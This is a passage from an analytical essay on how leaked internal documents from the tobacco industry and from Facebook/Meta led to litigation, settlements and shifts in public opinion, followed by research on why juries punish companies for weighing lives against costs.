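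In July 1995 Glantz and his colleagues published a series of articles on the documents in the Journal of the American Medical Association, while the industry's allies tried to end his federal research grant. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) concluded that Brown & Williamson and its parent had recognised more than thirty years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoke could cause cancer. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) found that lawyers had helped choose which outside scientists the industry funded, with little regard for scientific merit.

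Glantz's group also noted that the lawyers regularly steered scientists away from certain topics, and argued that new research should not have worried a company that really doubted smoking caused disease. That argument is reasonable, though a company that thought the charge false might still fear a misleading result that plaintiffs could use. The direct statements about addiction are better evidence. President Bill Clinton later said that the published summaries had influenced his decision to propose regulating nicotine as a drug.

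### Wigand and CBS

Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993. He could describe conversations among its managers that few memos recorded, but he had signed a confidentiality agreement. In August 1995 he recorded an interview for CBS's 60 Minutes. That month ABC apologised to Philip Morris to settle a libel suit over part of ABC's nicotine report. CBS's lawyers worried that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing Wigand to break his agreement, and in November 60 Minutes broadcast a version of the story without the interview.

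Mississippi's lawyers then questioned Wigand under oath for the state's lawsuit against the industry. The Wall Street Journal published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS finally showed the interview a week or so later. Wigand accused Brown & Williamson's former chief executive, one of the seven at the hearing, of lying to Congress about addiction. The leaked papers had already been public for months, so it is hard to say how much difference Wigand made. He did give reporters a living witness, and he was able to testify in a lawsuit despite the confidentiality agreement that had frightened CBS.

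### The first smoker whom the papers helped

In August 1996 a jury in Jacksonville, Florida, awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter and his wife. Carter, a former air-traffic controller, had smoked for more than forty years and lost half a lung to cancer. According to Frontline's *Grady Carter*, the judge had let the jury see 21 of the documents stolen from Brown & Williamson. Clarkin (1996) reported in *B&W gets smoked in court* that tobacco shares plunged. The company complained that the documents had unfairly prejudiced the jury, but the judge upheld the verdict. A Florida appeals court reversed it in 1998, mainly because it thought Carter had sued too late, and the state's Supreme Court reinstated it in 2000. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case, and the company paid.

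Two trials, Carter with 21 documents and Cipollone with 300, can't establish that documents about addiction succeed where documents about cancer fail. Cipollone's lawyers had also introduced documents about nicotine dependence. Carter's jurors found the company negligent and its cigarettes unreasonably dangerous, so they did not have to find a conspiracy. They had also lived through two years of news about nicotine.

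The longer record, from 1995 to 2005, is more convincing. Plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 tobacco cases that reached a verdict, or 41 percent. In the four decades before that, they had won almost no cases and collected no money. Douglas and colleagues call the new evidence of wrongdoing the most important difference between these cases and earlier ones. Still, the companies won most of the trials, and by the end of the period only seven plaintiffs had received any money, $115 million in all. One of the seven had sued over asbestos in a cigarette filter, an unusual complaint.

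### Minnesota digs for the rest

In 1994 Minnesota sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating smokers. Its lawyers thought they needed more documents, though many other plaintiffs' lawyers thought they already had enough. Over four years the state obtained about 35 million pages, including many from the 1950s and 1960s that no earlier plaintiff had seen.

The companies fought over nearly every document request. Walburn, one of Minnesota's lawyers, recalled that their opponents said they could not understand phrases such as "smoking and health". Some of the papers the companies eventually produced were about tobacco beetles. Minnesota needed sixteen months and eight trial court orders to get the companies' indexes to their own files, and the appeals went as far as the US Supreme Court.

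The companies withheld roughly 39,000 documents, claiming they were confidential legal advice. The trial judge ruled that many were scientific and so not covered by legal privilege, and that others lost that protection because they showed evidence of crime or fraud. In April 1998, the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House Commerce Committee, had subpoenaed the same documents, and he released them to the public that month, before the trial ended.

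The tobacco documents added little to the medical evidence on disease, but they showed what the companies knew about it. In a 1955 survey, an R.J. Reynolds scientist cited other researchers' finding that people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had about fifty times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. With that survey in its lawyers' files, the company could hardly say that it knew of no serious evidence. In a 1958 report, three British scientists who had met people from nearly every American tobacco company wrote that, with one exception, those they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Forty years later, Philip Morris's chief executive testified in Minnesota, "I don't know if anybody has died."

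The documents on nicotine added more because they dealt with how companies designed cigarettes. In 1969 William Dunn, a Philip Morris researcher, asked whether the company wanted to promote smoke as a drug. He wrote that it "is, of course," a drug, but warned of "dangerous FDA implications" if the idea got out. In 1973 R.J. Reynolds studied why Philip Morris's Marlboro was succeeding, concluded that making the smoke less acidic had increased its supply of fast-acting nicotine, and set out to copy the approach.

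The third subject, marketing to the young, was perhaps the most harmful to the choice defence, since few people think a 14-year-old has made a considered decision to smoke for life. WHO's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (2002) quotes a 1978 Lorillard memo that reads, "the base of our business is the high school student". R.J. Reynolds wanted Camel to sell better among people aged 14 to 24. In 1987, a Philip Morris employee regretted that price increases had stopped 600,000 teenagers from starting.

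Walburn argued that if such papers had come out in the 1950s, they would have changed the history of tobacco litigation. That may be true of the early cases, which the companies won by disputing the science. The Cipollone verdict suggests that the papers would not have been enough once the companies began arguing that smoking was a personal choice.

Minnesota's lawyers copied only one or two percent of the documents they received, and they chose them to win a trial, so a company might fairly object that its worst moments were not typical. Some documents also proved less than they seemed to. In 1969 R.J. Reynolds's research director promised to remove reports from the files if the company's lawsuits required it. But nothing that came out on the day jurors saw his letter showed that anyone had done so, according to *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted*, an Associated Press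 story in the Minnesota Daily. Still, the claim that critics had taken documents out of context was much weaker here than in the Pinto case, because similar statements turned up at several companies over decades and outsiders could soon read the rest of the documents.

### A settlement without a finding, then a finding without much money

The companies settled with Minnesota in May 1998, after the state presented its case but before the jury decided. They agreed to pay $6.6 billion and keep the documents open to the public, without admitting anything. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, had insisted on getting the papers and refused to join an earlier national deal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tobacco Foes Win a Vast Memo Arsenal*.

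In November 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, promising at least $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, close the Tobacco Institute, put the documents online, and add papers from later lawsuits. Again they admitted no liability. The archive has probably helped critics more than any single memo in it, because later plaintiffs' lawyers didn't have to spend four years in court to get the papers.

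A court ruled on the industry's conduct as a whole in 2006. The Justice Department had spent four years on a criminal investigation, but the only conviction was for a misdemeanour by a contractor that had helped Brown & Williamson develop high-nicotine tobacco. In 1999 the department instead sued the companies under federal civil racketeering law. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" about the effects of smoking. She also found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine. Because she was judging a pattern of conduct, the government did not have to show why any particular person had smoked, which had been the hardest part of Cipollone's case.

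The penalties were weak compared with the findings. Higher courts had already ruled that the government could not take the companies' past profits. Kessler banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette brands and ordered the companies to publish corrections, which did not begin to appear until 2017.

### Whom did Americans blame?

Gallup first asked Americans in May 1997 whether smokers or tobacco companies were to blame for smokers' health problems. The figures below, from its series *Tobacco and Smoking*, combine respondents who blamed one side "mostly" with those who blamed it "completely".

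| Date | Companies | Both equally | Smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 25% | 10% | 64% |
| September 1999 | 30% | 13% | 55% |
| July 2004 | 22% | 11% | 66% |
| July 2006 | 24% | 9% | 64% |
| July 2007 | 31% | 9% | 56% |
| July 2008 | 24% | 8% | 66% |

Public opinion ended up where it had started after eleven years that included the Minnesota archive, the national settlement and the racketeering judgment. The companies polled worst in September 1999, the week the Justice Department sued them, and in July 2007, eleven months after Kessler's ruling. Both shifts soon disappeared. They may reflect news at the time, or only the normal sampling variation in polls of about a thousand people.

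The series has no baseline from before the Williams papers became public, because it begins in May 1997, two years afterwards. Another Gallup question comes closer to providing one. In March 1994, two months before the box reached Glantz, 61 percent of Americans said they sympathised with smokers because smokers were addicted. The figure was 53 percent in September 1997 and 58 percent in 2007. If the papers on nicotine had persuaded many people that smokers were not free to stop, sympathy should have risen. Most Americans already thought smokers were addicted, and many of them still blamed smokers.

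In the September 1999 poll, 51 percent sided with the Justice Department's lawsuit and 42 percent with the companies, though only 30 percent put most of the blame on the companies. People may not see a contradiction, since someone can believe that a smoker should have quit and also that a company should pay for lying to him. Smokers often took the first view. "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me," said a participant in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, a focus-group study. In another group, a man objected that nobody could choose responsibly without knowing what was in a cigarette.

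The revelations didn't visibly reduce smoking at first, either. MMWR's *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults* (1999) reports that 25.0 percent of adults smoked in 1993 and 24.7 percent in 1997.

The effect on the press is harder to judge, because people remember heavy coverage but it is difficult to measure. ABC's apology and CBS's retreat show that the companies could still intimidate large news organisations in 1995. Within a year or two, Frontline was stating as fact that tobacco executives had known cigarettes were addictive and harmful and had concealed it. By then, many reporters had stopped treating the critics' account, at least of what the companies knew, as one side's allegation.

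### Second-hand smoke, the states and the regulator

Even without the documents, second-hand smoke undermined the industry's defence that smoking was a choice, because a waitress or a child breathing it had not chosen to smoke. The share of Americans who wanted a total ban on smoking in restaurants rose from 17 percent in 1987 to 38 percent by March 1994, before the documents leaked. Support then barely moved until the end of the decade and passed half in 2005. The archive later showed how hard the companies had worked to obscure the evidence on second-hand smoke.

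The states' lawsuits had a similar advantage. Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* explains that the companies could not tell a jury that a state suing over its medical bills had known the risks, because the state had never smoked. Forty states had sued by mid-1997, and together they could afford to litigate for years, which made the old tactic of exhausting the plaintiff much less useful.

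The timing makes it hard to credit the Minnesota archive with the settlements. The companies had accepted a $368 billion national deal in June 1997, ten months before the 39,000 disputed documents came out, and had settled with Mississippi, Florida and Texas by the following January. The Williams papers and Wigand's testimony were public by then. The companies also knew what their files contained and how close Minnesota was to getting them, so even unreleased papers could have pushed them to settle. The states' legal theory probably did more than the documents to make the industry's losses so large, but the documents gave the states evidence of fraud and made a jury trial riskier for the companies.

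The clearest test of the documents' influence was in Congress, where they were not enough to get a bill passed. The national deal needed legislation, and a Senate committee had approved a tougher version that would have cost the industry $516 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco’s Files Opened for Trial Use* reported that when the Supreme Court cleared the way for the 39,000 documents, Senator Frank Lautenberg predicted that they would be "like 39,000 new lobbyists against the tobacco industry". The bill died in the Senate two months later.

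The FDA had started investigating nicotine before the Williams papers reached Glantz, but the papers gave it evidence that companies intended cigarettes to deliver a drug. The agency claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that authority. Congress did so in June 2009, fifteen years after the executives' testimony. In a Gallup poll that month, 46 percent of Americans approved of the new law and 52 percent disapproved.

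## How did the Facebook Files lead to verdicts and a settlement?

The Facebook Files started the process but supplied only part of the evidence. After the Wall Street Journal published them in September 2021, a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation. The lawsuits that followed produced records and testimony that went well beyond the documents Frances Haugen had copied. Almost five years passed between the first article and the main settlement. The best-known leaked slide, about teenage girls and body image, is weak evidence that Instagram harms girls but better evidence that Facebook had reason to worry about them and kept this from the public.

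### From an internal network to the Senate

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work on political misinformation. After the 2020 presidential election, the company broke up her team, and around then she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Journal. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of research, presentations and staff discussions from an internal network open to most employees.

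With help from Whistleblower Aid, a legal non-profit, she filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors. The complaints compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research. Taking a concern about teenagers to a financial regulator made sense because no American agency had the job of checking whether social media were safe, and federal law protects people who report to the commission from retaliation.

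The Journal's series began on September 13 with an article about a programme that exempted millions of prominent users from Facebook's normal rules. The article on teenage girls came the next day. Others covered anti-vaccine comments, the company's weak response to human traffickers and drug cartels, and a change to the news feed that some staff thought rewarded outrage. Haugen revealed her name on 60 Minutes on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Facebook tried to discredit her by stressing how little she had to do with the research on teenagers. Later that month, a consortium of 17 American news organisations began publishing articles based on redacted copies of the documents that her lawyers had given to Congress.

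Facebook's earlier statements made the leak more damaging. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the research he had seen suggested social apps could be good for people's mental health. In August two senators asked Facebook for its internal research on young people. The company replied but did not provide the studies, and the Journal published their contents a month later.

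The states' investigation began in November 2021, according to *California Leads Group of 33 Attorneys General in Lawsuit Against Meta* (McLaughlin, 2023). The Associated Press article *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces it to newspaper reports, first of all the Journal's. The timing fits, but 44 attorneys general had already urged Facebook in May 2021 to abandon its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. The attorneys general learned from the leak which documents to ask for. The leak also gave Facebook a reason to pause the children's version, which it did two weeks after the series began.

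Matthew Bergman, a private lawyer who had spent much of his career representing people with asbestos diseases, has said that Haugen's disclosures led him to set up a firm to sue social media companies.

### One in three teenage girls

In 2019 Facebook's researchers asked Instagram users about twelve problems, including loneliness, anxiety, sadness and body image. They asked those who had recently had one of these problems whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or made no difference. One slide had the heading "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". A March 2020 presentation worded a similar result more carefully: 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

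The heading overstated the result because the researchers asked the second question only of girls who reported body-image problems. If 40 of every 100 girls had reported them, about 13 of the 100 would have blamed Instagram, not 33. Of the girls who reported these problems, 68 percent said Instagram had made no difference or had helped.

Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, made much the same points in the company's reply. She added that for the eleven problems other than body image, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. The company then released the slides with notes explaining that the research could not establish causes. It also said that some of the research had relied on only 40 teenagers, though that number seems to come from interviews and group discussions, not the survey behind the slide.

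Several independent psychologists agreed that the survey provided little evidence about cause. Candice Odgers, of the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that teenagers usually say yes when researchers ask whether social media are bad for them. But studies that compare their actual use with separate measures of well-being find little or no connection. Laurence Steinberg, of Temple University, warned in the New York Times that girls who already feel bad may spend more time on Instagram. Jonathan Haidt, of New York University, disagreed, arguing that the slides fitted a larger body of evidence of harm to girls, a harm that averages across all teenagers tend to hide.

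A committee of the US National Academies reviewed that larger body of evidence in 2023. It concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but accepted that some young people come to harm. A girl can report reliably that she felt worse after looking at Instagram, but she can't know how she would have felt that year without it, and Facebook's survey had no comparison group for estimating this.

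Facebook was therefore right that critics had read too much into the slide. But it was in a poor position to complain that outsiders lacked context, because its own researchers had written the heading for colleagues deciding what to change, and the company had just declined to show such research to two senators.

### What the lawsuits added

McLaughlin reported that 33 attorneys general sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in federal court in October 2023. Others sued in their own states' courts. They accused Meta of designing features to keep children on its apps, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

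The first public version of the federal complaint had long passages blacked out. A fuller version, released that November, revealed that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of users under 13 on Instagram since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. The states had also obtained emails about filters that imitate plastic surgery. Some of Zuckerberg's senior staff wanted to ban the filters permanently, but he refused, citing user demand and a lack of data showing harm.

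Records from the parallel suits by families and school districts became public in November 2025. They described an abandoned Meta project from 2020, code-named Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. One employee worried that keeping quiet about the result would resemble what cigarette companies had done. Meta said the method was flawed because participants already expected Facebook to be bad for them, which is a reasonable objection since they knew they had quit. The study also wasn't about teenage girls on Instagram, but it came closer than the famous slide to testing whether social media causes harm.

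Haugen's documents showed that researchers knew of problems, and the states also had a witness who could testify that he had told senior executives about them. Arturo Béjar had been an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant in 2019. He helped with a survey in which about one in eight Instagram users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. He emailed the findings to Zuckerberg and other executives on the day Haugen testified in 2021, and told the Senate about it two years later.

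Arturo Béjar was the states' first important witness when their federal case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). He told the jury that the company put user numbers ahead of child safety.

### The results of 2026

By then Meta had already lost twice in front of juries. The table covers the main decisions about young users.

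| Date in 2026 | Case | Decision | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico, first phase | Jury found that Meta broke consumer protection law | $375 million | Meta says it will appeal |
| March 25 | A young woman in Los Angeles | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent | $6 million | Both companies are appealing |
| August 6 | New Mexico, second phase | Judge found that Meta's platforms are a public nuisance | $567 million | Meta says it will appeal |
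| August 26 | 47 states and four other jurisdictions | Settlement | Up to $17.2 billion | In force since August 27 |

The New Mexico case was only loosely connected to the Facebook Files. The state sued in December 2023, after its investigators set up accounts posing as children, and the suit focused mainly on sexual exploitation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), jurors decided after nearly seven weeks of evidence that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation. They found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. New Mexico had asked for $2.2 billion. One juror called the outcome a compromise, according to DW.

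In the second phase, a judge sitting without a jury ordered Meta to pay for programmes to repair the damage and to accept five years of supervised changes. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), these changes include time limits for users under 18 and a ban on overnight notifications. The judge left it to the state legislature to decide whether to require hard age verification. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that Meta thinks the case misrepresents its safety record.

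The Los Angeles case was a bellwether trial, which a court holds first to indicate how similar claims are likely to fare. New Mexico had to prove that Meta misled consumers, while the Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the design of Instagram and YouTube had harmed one particular person, a question on which individual smokers' cases had often failed. The award was tiny for companies of that size, but the verdict shows that a plaintiff can win despite the dispute over causation. It doesn't settle the scientific question, since jurors need only find a claim more likely true than not. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. By mid-July YouTube had joined Meta in appealing, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*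 (2026).

### Two hours a day

The two sides settled little more than a week into the Oakland trial. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying, and Zuckerberg was due to follow. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts told Ortutay and Chan that such a sum was unlikely if not impossible.

California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out what Meta must do for users under 18 in the participating states. The main requirements are:

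- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised
- checks to identify users under 18 and remove children under 13
- an independent auditor, and a ban on false statements about safety features

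The ban on surgery filters reverses the decision in Zuckerberg's emails. Other terms are looser than they sound. Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count toward the two-hour limit, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Meta has until late February 2027 to make most of the changes, so nobody can yet say whether they help. The time limits last five years, but they become stricter and last the full ten-year term if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent duties.

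States are certain to receive about $11.7 billion over ten years. They will receive another $5 billion only if those rivals adopt similar limits and the richest of them pay comparable sums. The rest of the $17.2 billion covers legal costs and a separate privacy dispute. The guaranteed payments come to roughly $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. The settlement lets families and school districts continue their own suits. State officials called it the biggest consumer protection victory since the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, News From The States reported. But Minnesota's tobacco settlement opened the companies' files to everyone, while Meta's lets an auditor see internal records and gives the public an executive summary of each report. The judge approved the deal within hours but had misgivings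 about how Meta was handling claims of attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

### Why the teenagers and not the misinformation?

Only one of the Journal's first five articles was about teenagers, and Haugen herself had worked on misinformation. In the files, staff reported that the 2018 change to the news feed spread false and violent posts, and others criticised the company's response to the groups that organised before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. These warnings were serious, but they did not lead to a wave of American lawsuits like the one over harm to teenagers.

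Much of the difference comes from the law. Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the US Constitution protects a great deal of false speech. Both would be obstacles for a state that sued Facebook for spreading lies about an election. The lawyers for children avoided these obstacles by suing over notifications, endless feeds and the company's own promises. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims about Instagram's design.

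Politics also favored a focus on children. Democrats mostly complained that Facebook removed too little content, and many Republicans complained that it removed too much, so the parties could agree that the company behaved badly without agreeing on a remedy. Both could support keeping children off their phones in the middle of the night. The eight states that led the investigation included Democratic-leaning California and Massachusetts and Republican-leaning Florida, Nebraska and Tennessee.

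The victims also differed. A parent can tell a jury what happened to one girl, and the jurors can decide whether to believe it. Identifying someone whom a particular false post injured is far harder, as is showing that he wouldn't have believed the same thing anyway. Many of the identifiable people killed in political violence lived far from American courts. In 2025 a Kenyan court agreed to hear a suit in which relatives of people killed in Ethiopia's civil war say that Facebook's algorithms promoted the posts that incited the attacks.

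Misinformation returned to an American courtroom in the autumn of 2026, in a second New Mexico case. The state had sued in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. In September a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. But the jurors rejected the state's claims that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content such as misinformation about Covid-19, as Schuettler (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

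On October 21 the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, more than the whole multistate settlement. He found that the company had kept making promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). Meta says it will appeal, and the state's attorney general expects the appeal to take three or four years. The company argued that New Mexico never showed that anyone in the state had seen the statements, relied on them or been harmed by them.

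That objection helps explain why the case got so far. The jury had to decide only whether Facebook had told the truth about itself, not whether misinformation had hurt anyone. Critics could probably have used more of Haugen's files this way. But the suit grew out of a scandal that was already three years old when she left the company, so the files contributed little to it.

### Brussels and Washington

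The European Union went further than the United States on both subjects. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for children, public debate and elections. The European Commission proposed the law in December 2020, before Haugen came forward, so she can't have prompted it. But she spoke to the European Parliament while members were working on the text, and the EU adopted it in 2022. In April 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had failed to keep out children under 13, and in July it made another preliminary finding that their addictive design broke the law. The maximum fine is 6 percent of annual worldwide turnover.

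In February 2022, the two senators who had led Haugen's hearing introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, partly because some members feared that it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but it stalled again.

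The states obtained from Meta much of what Congress had failed to require. According to AEI, an American think tank, critics argue that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them, and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". Others think Meta paid too little. The complaint about regulatory capture has some force, since Meta negotiated terms that press its competitors to accept the same limits. But a company may agree to restrictions that a legislature could not impose, and after five years without a federal law the states had few other ways to get them.

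### Coverage and blame

The critics won over the press quickly and, on the findings about teenagers, almost completely. In 2026 Ortutay and Chan wrote, without attributing the claim to anyone, that the 2021 reports had found the company knew of the harm Instagram can cause. Many news stories repeated the one-in-three figure without mentioning which girls had answered the question.

It is less clear that the public blames the companies. The first New Mexico verdict, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign of a shift in how the public sees social media companies, came from a dozen jurors who had listened to evidence for weeks and were not a sample of the public. In a CNN poll of November 2021, about three-quarters of American adults said that Facebook was making society worse, but more of them blamed the way some people used it than the way the company ran it. Gallup's respondents similarly put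 more of the blame for smoking's harms on smokers than on tobacco companies.

The share of American teenagers who thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. Only 14 percent said it had a mostly negative effect on them personally. Pew's questions didn't cover who was to blame, and the rise followed so much other news and argument about phones that the leak can't be the only cause.

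The critics made gains in court and won changes to the product long after the coverage. Ford agreed to recall the Pinto ten months after Mother Jones published its article. The national tobacco settlement came four and a half years after a box of stolen papers reached Stanton Glantz, and Meta's settlement took slightly longer. A girl who was 13 when the Journal described the slide had turned 18, or was about to, when Meta agreed to the limits. Investors seem to have been fairly relaxed throughout. Schuettler noted that Meta's shares rose 2 percent on the day of the $25 billion judgment.

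## Why does proof that a company knew weigh so heavily?

People seem to punish a company for having weighed lives against money, even when it correctly calculated that a safety measure would cost more than it was worth. The best controlled evidence comes from mock jurors, but it answers only part of the question because the companies they judged had calculated a risk and had not lied about it. Experiments on competing political arguments help explain how a revelation can displace an account that people have heard for years, and why the change often doesn't last.

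### Five hundred mock jurors

A common test of carelessness in American law is a formula credited to Judge Learned Hand. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss from the accident. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which B < P × L. If it does this calculation honestly and finds that B is larger than P × L, it shouldn't owe any damages, let alone punitive ones.

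In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2000) tested how jurors judge a company that analyzed a risk and chose not to reduce it. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults one of several versions of a written account of a car accident. In some versions, the company had not analyzed the risk. In others, it had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the benefit and decided on that basis not to change the car. The analyses also put different values on a life.

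Viscusi reported that even sound cost-benefit analyses by companies "did not reduce the likelihood of punitive damages", and in the summary of a working-paper version he wrote that analyses made such awards more frequent. Companies that used a higher value of life, as government agencies do, received heavier penalties. He attributed this to anchoring, people's tendency to let an estimate drift toward a number they have just seen. A juror who reads that the company valued a life at $3 million may feel that a $1 million penalty is too light, though the same penalty might have seemed like plenty without that figure.

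The result is perverse, because a company that puts a higher value on life and follows its own analysis will pay for more safety improvements.

Viscusi thought real juries had behaved in the same way. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer, Edward Ivey, multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 and divided the result by the 41 million GM cars on the road, which came to about $2.40 a car. The judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

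Another jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy, Sergio Jimenez, died when the rear door of a Dodge Caravan opened in a crash. A new latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. Viscusi argued that jurors in such cases compare the cost per vehicle with one identifiable death, when they should compare the cost for the whole fleet with the number of deaths the part would prevent.

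He was right about the method, but it doesn't obviously help Chrysler. By 2015, American transport policy valued preventing a death at $9.1 million (Viscusi, 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*). At 50 cents per van, the latch would have been worth its cost if it saved one life in about 18 million vans. Chrysler maintained that the defect posed no significant risk, and an appeals court threw out the punitive award in 2001. But if the latch would have done any good at all, a juror who was simply appalled by the 50 cents may have reached the same conclusion as an economist weighing costs and benefits.

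### Bias, or a different idea of blame?

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted the finding for the sake of argument but disagreed about the explanation. The finding didn't surprise him, given the outrage over the Pinto memo, which he described as the basis for Ford's decision not to change the car.

Viscusi attributed the result to hindsight bias, in which people who know that something happened overestimate how predictable it was. Demonstrating that bias requires comparing people who know the outcome with people who don't, but everyone in Viscusi's study knew about the accident. He also had no evidence that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. The versions differed in the company's reason for not spending the money, and MacCoun suggested that people might be responding to that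 reason. Their ideas of justice and blame may conflict with the logic of risk analysis.

The disagreement matters because Viscusi wanted juries to have much less say over punitive damages. His proposal makes sense if jurors misjudge probabilities, but it is harder to defend if they understand the company's reasoning and condemn it as callous. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), the law professor Neal Feigenson made a similar objection to a book by Viscusi and four colleagues. He argued that the book judged jurors mainly by whether their awards would deter the right amount of risk, and ignored retribution, another purpose of punitive damages.

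Later experiments gave similar results. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the sums varied with how the lawyers presented the analysis. Jurors also failed to follow instructions he had designed to produce efficient awards. Feigenson describes another experiment, in which participants read about a defective aeroplane. The repair cost more than the expected harm in all four versions of the case, so the airline wasn't negligent by Learned Hand's formula, but 84 percent of participants still voted for punitive damages.

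Viscusi and his co-authors produced these follow-ups themselves, so they are not independent checks. ExxonMobil partly sponsored their research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Feigenson declined to hold the funding against them. He found most of the experimental results convincing but thought the team presented them in a way that made juries look worse than the data warranted.

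The 84 percent figure doesn't predict what happens in court. In 2005 American state courts awarded punitive damages in about one in twenty of the civil trials that plaintiffs won, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Most of those trials involved nothing like a defective aeroplane, but someone reading a short story alone also has an easier job than a juror who hears weeks of evidence from both sides. MacCoun pointed out that such simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials.

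Deliberation could push the results either way. In the experiments Feigenson reviewed, discussion made awards larger and more erratic. MacCoun cited other research in which groups were somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals.

Judges may also react differently from jurors. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jurors he studied and were less inclined to expect zero risk. MacCoun doubted a similar claim from an earlier study, partly because another scholar reanalyzed its data and found roughly comparable biases in judges and jurors.

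### The offence of doing the sum

Research on taboo trade-offs supports MacCoun's suggestion. In a taboo trade-off, someone exchanges something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. Philip Tetlock and colleagues described the standard experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Some participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. Others read a version in which he had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy.

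People thought better of Robert if he agonised over a choice between two boys. But when he had to choose between a boy and money, they wanted him to know the answer at once, and they thought worse of him for agonising even if he paid for the transplant in the end.

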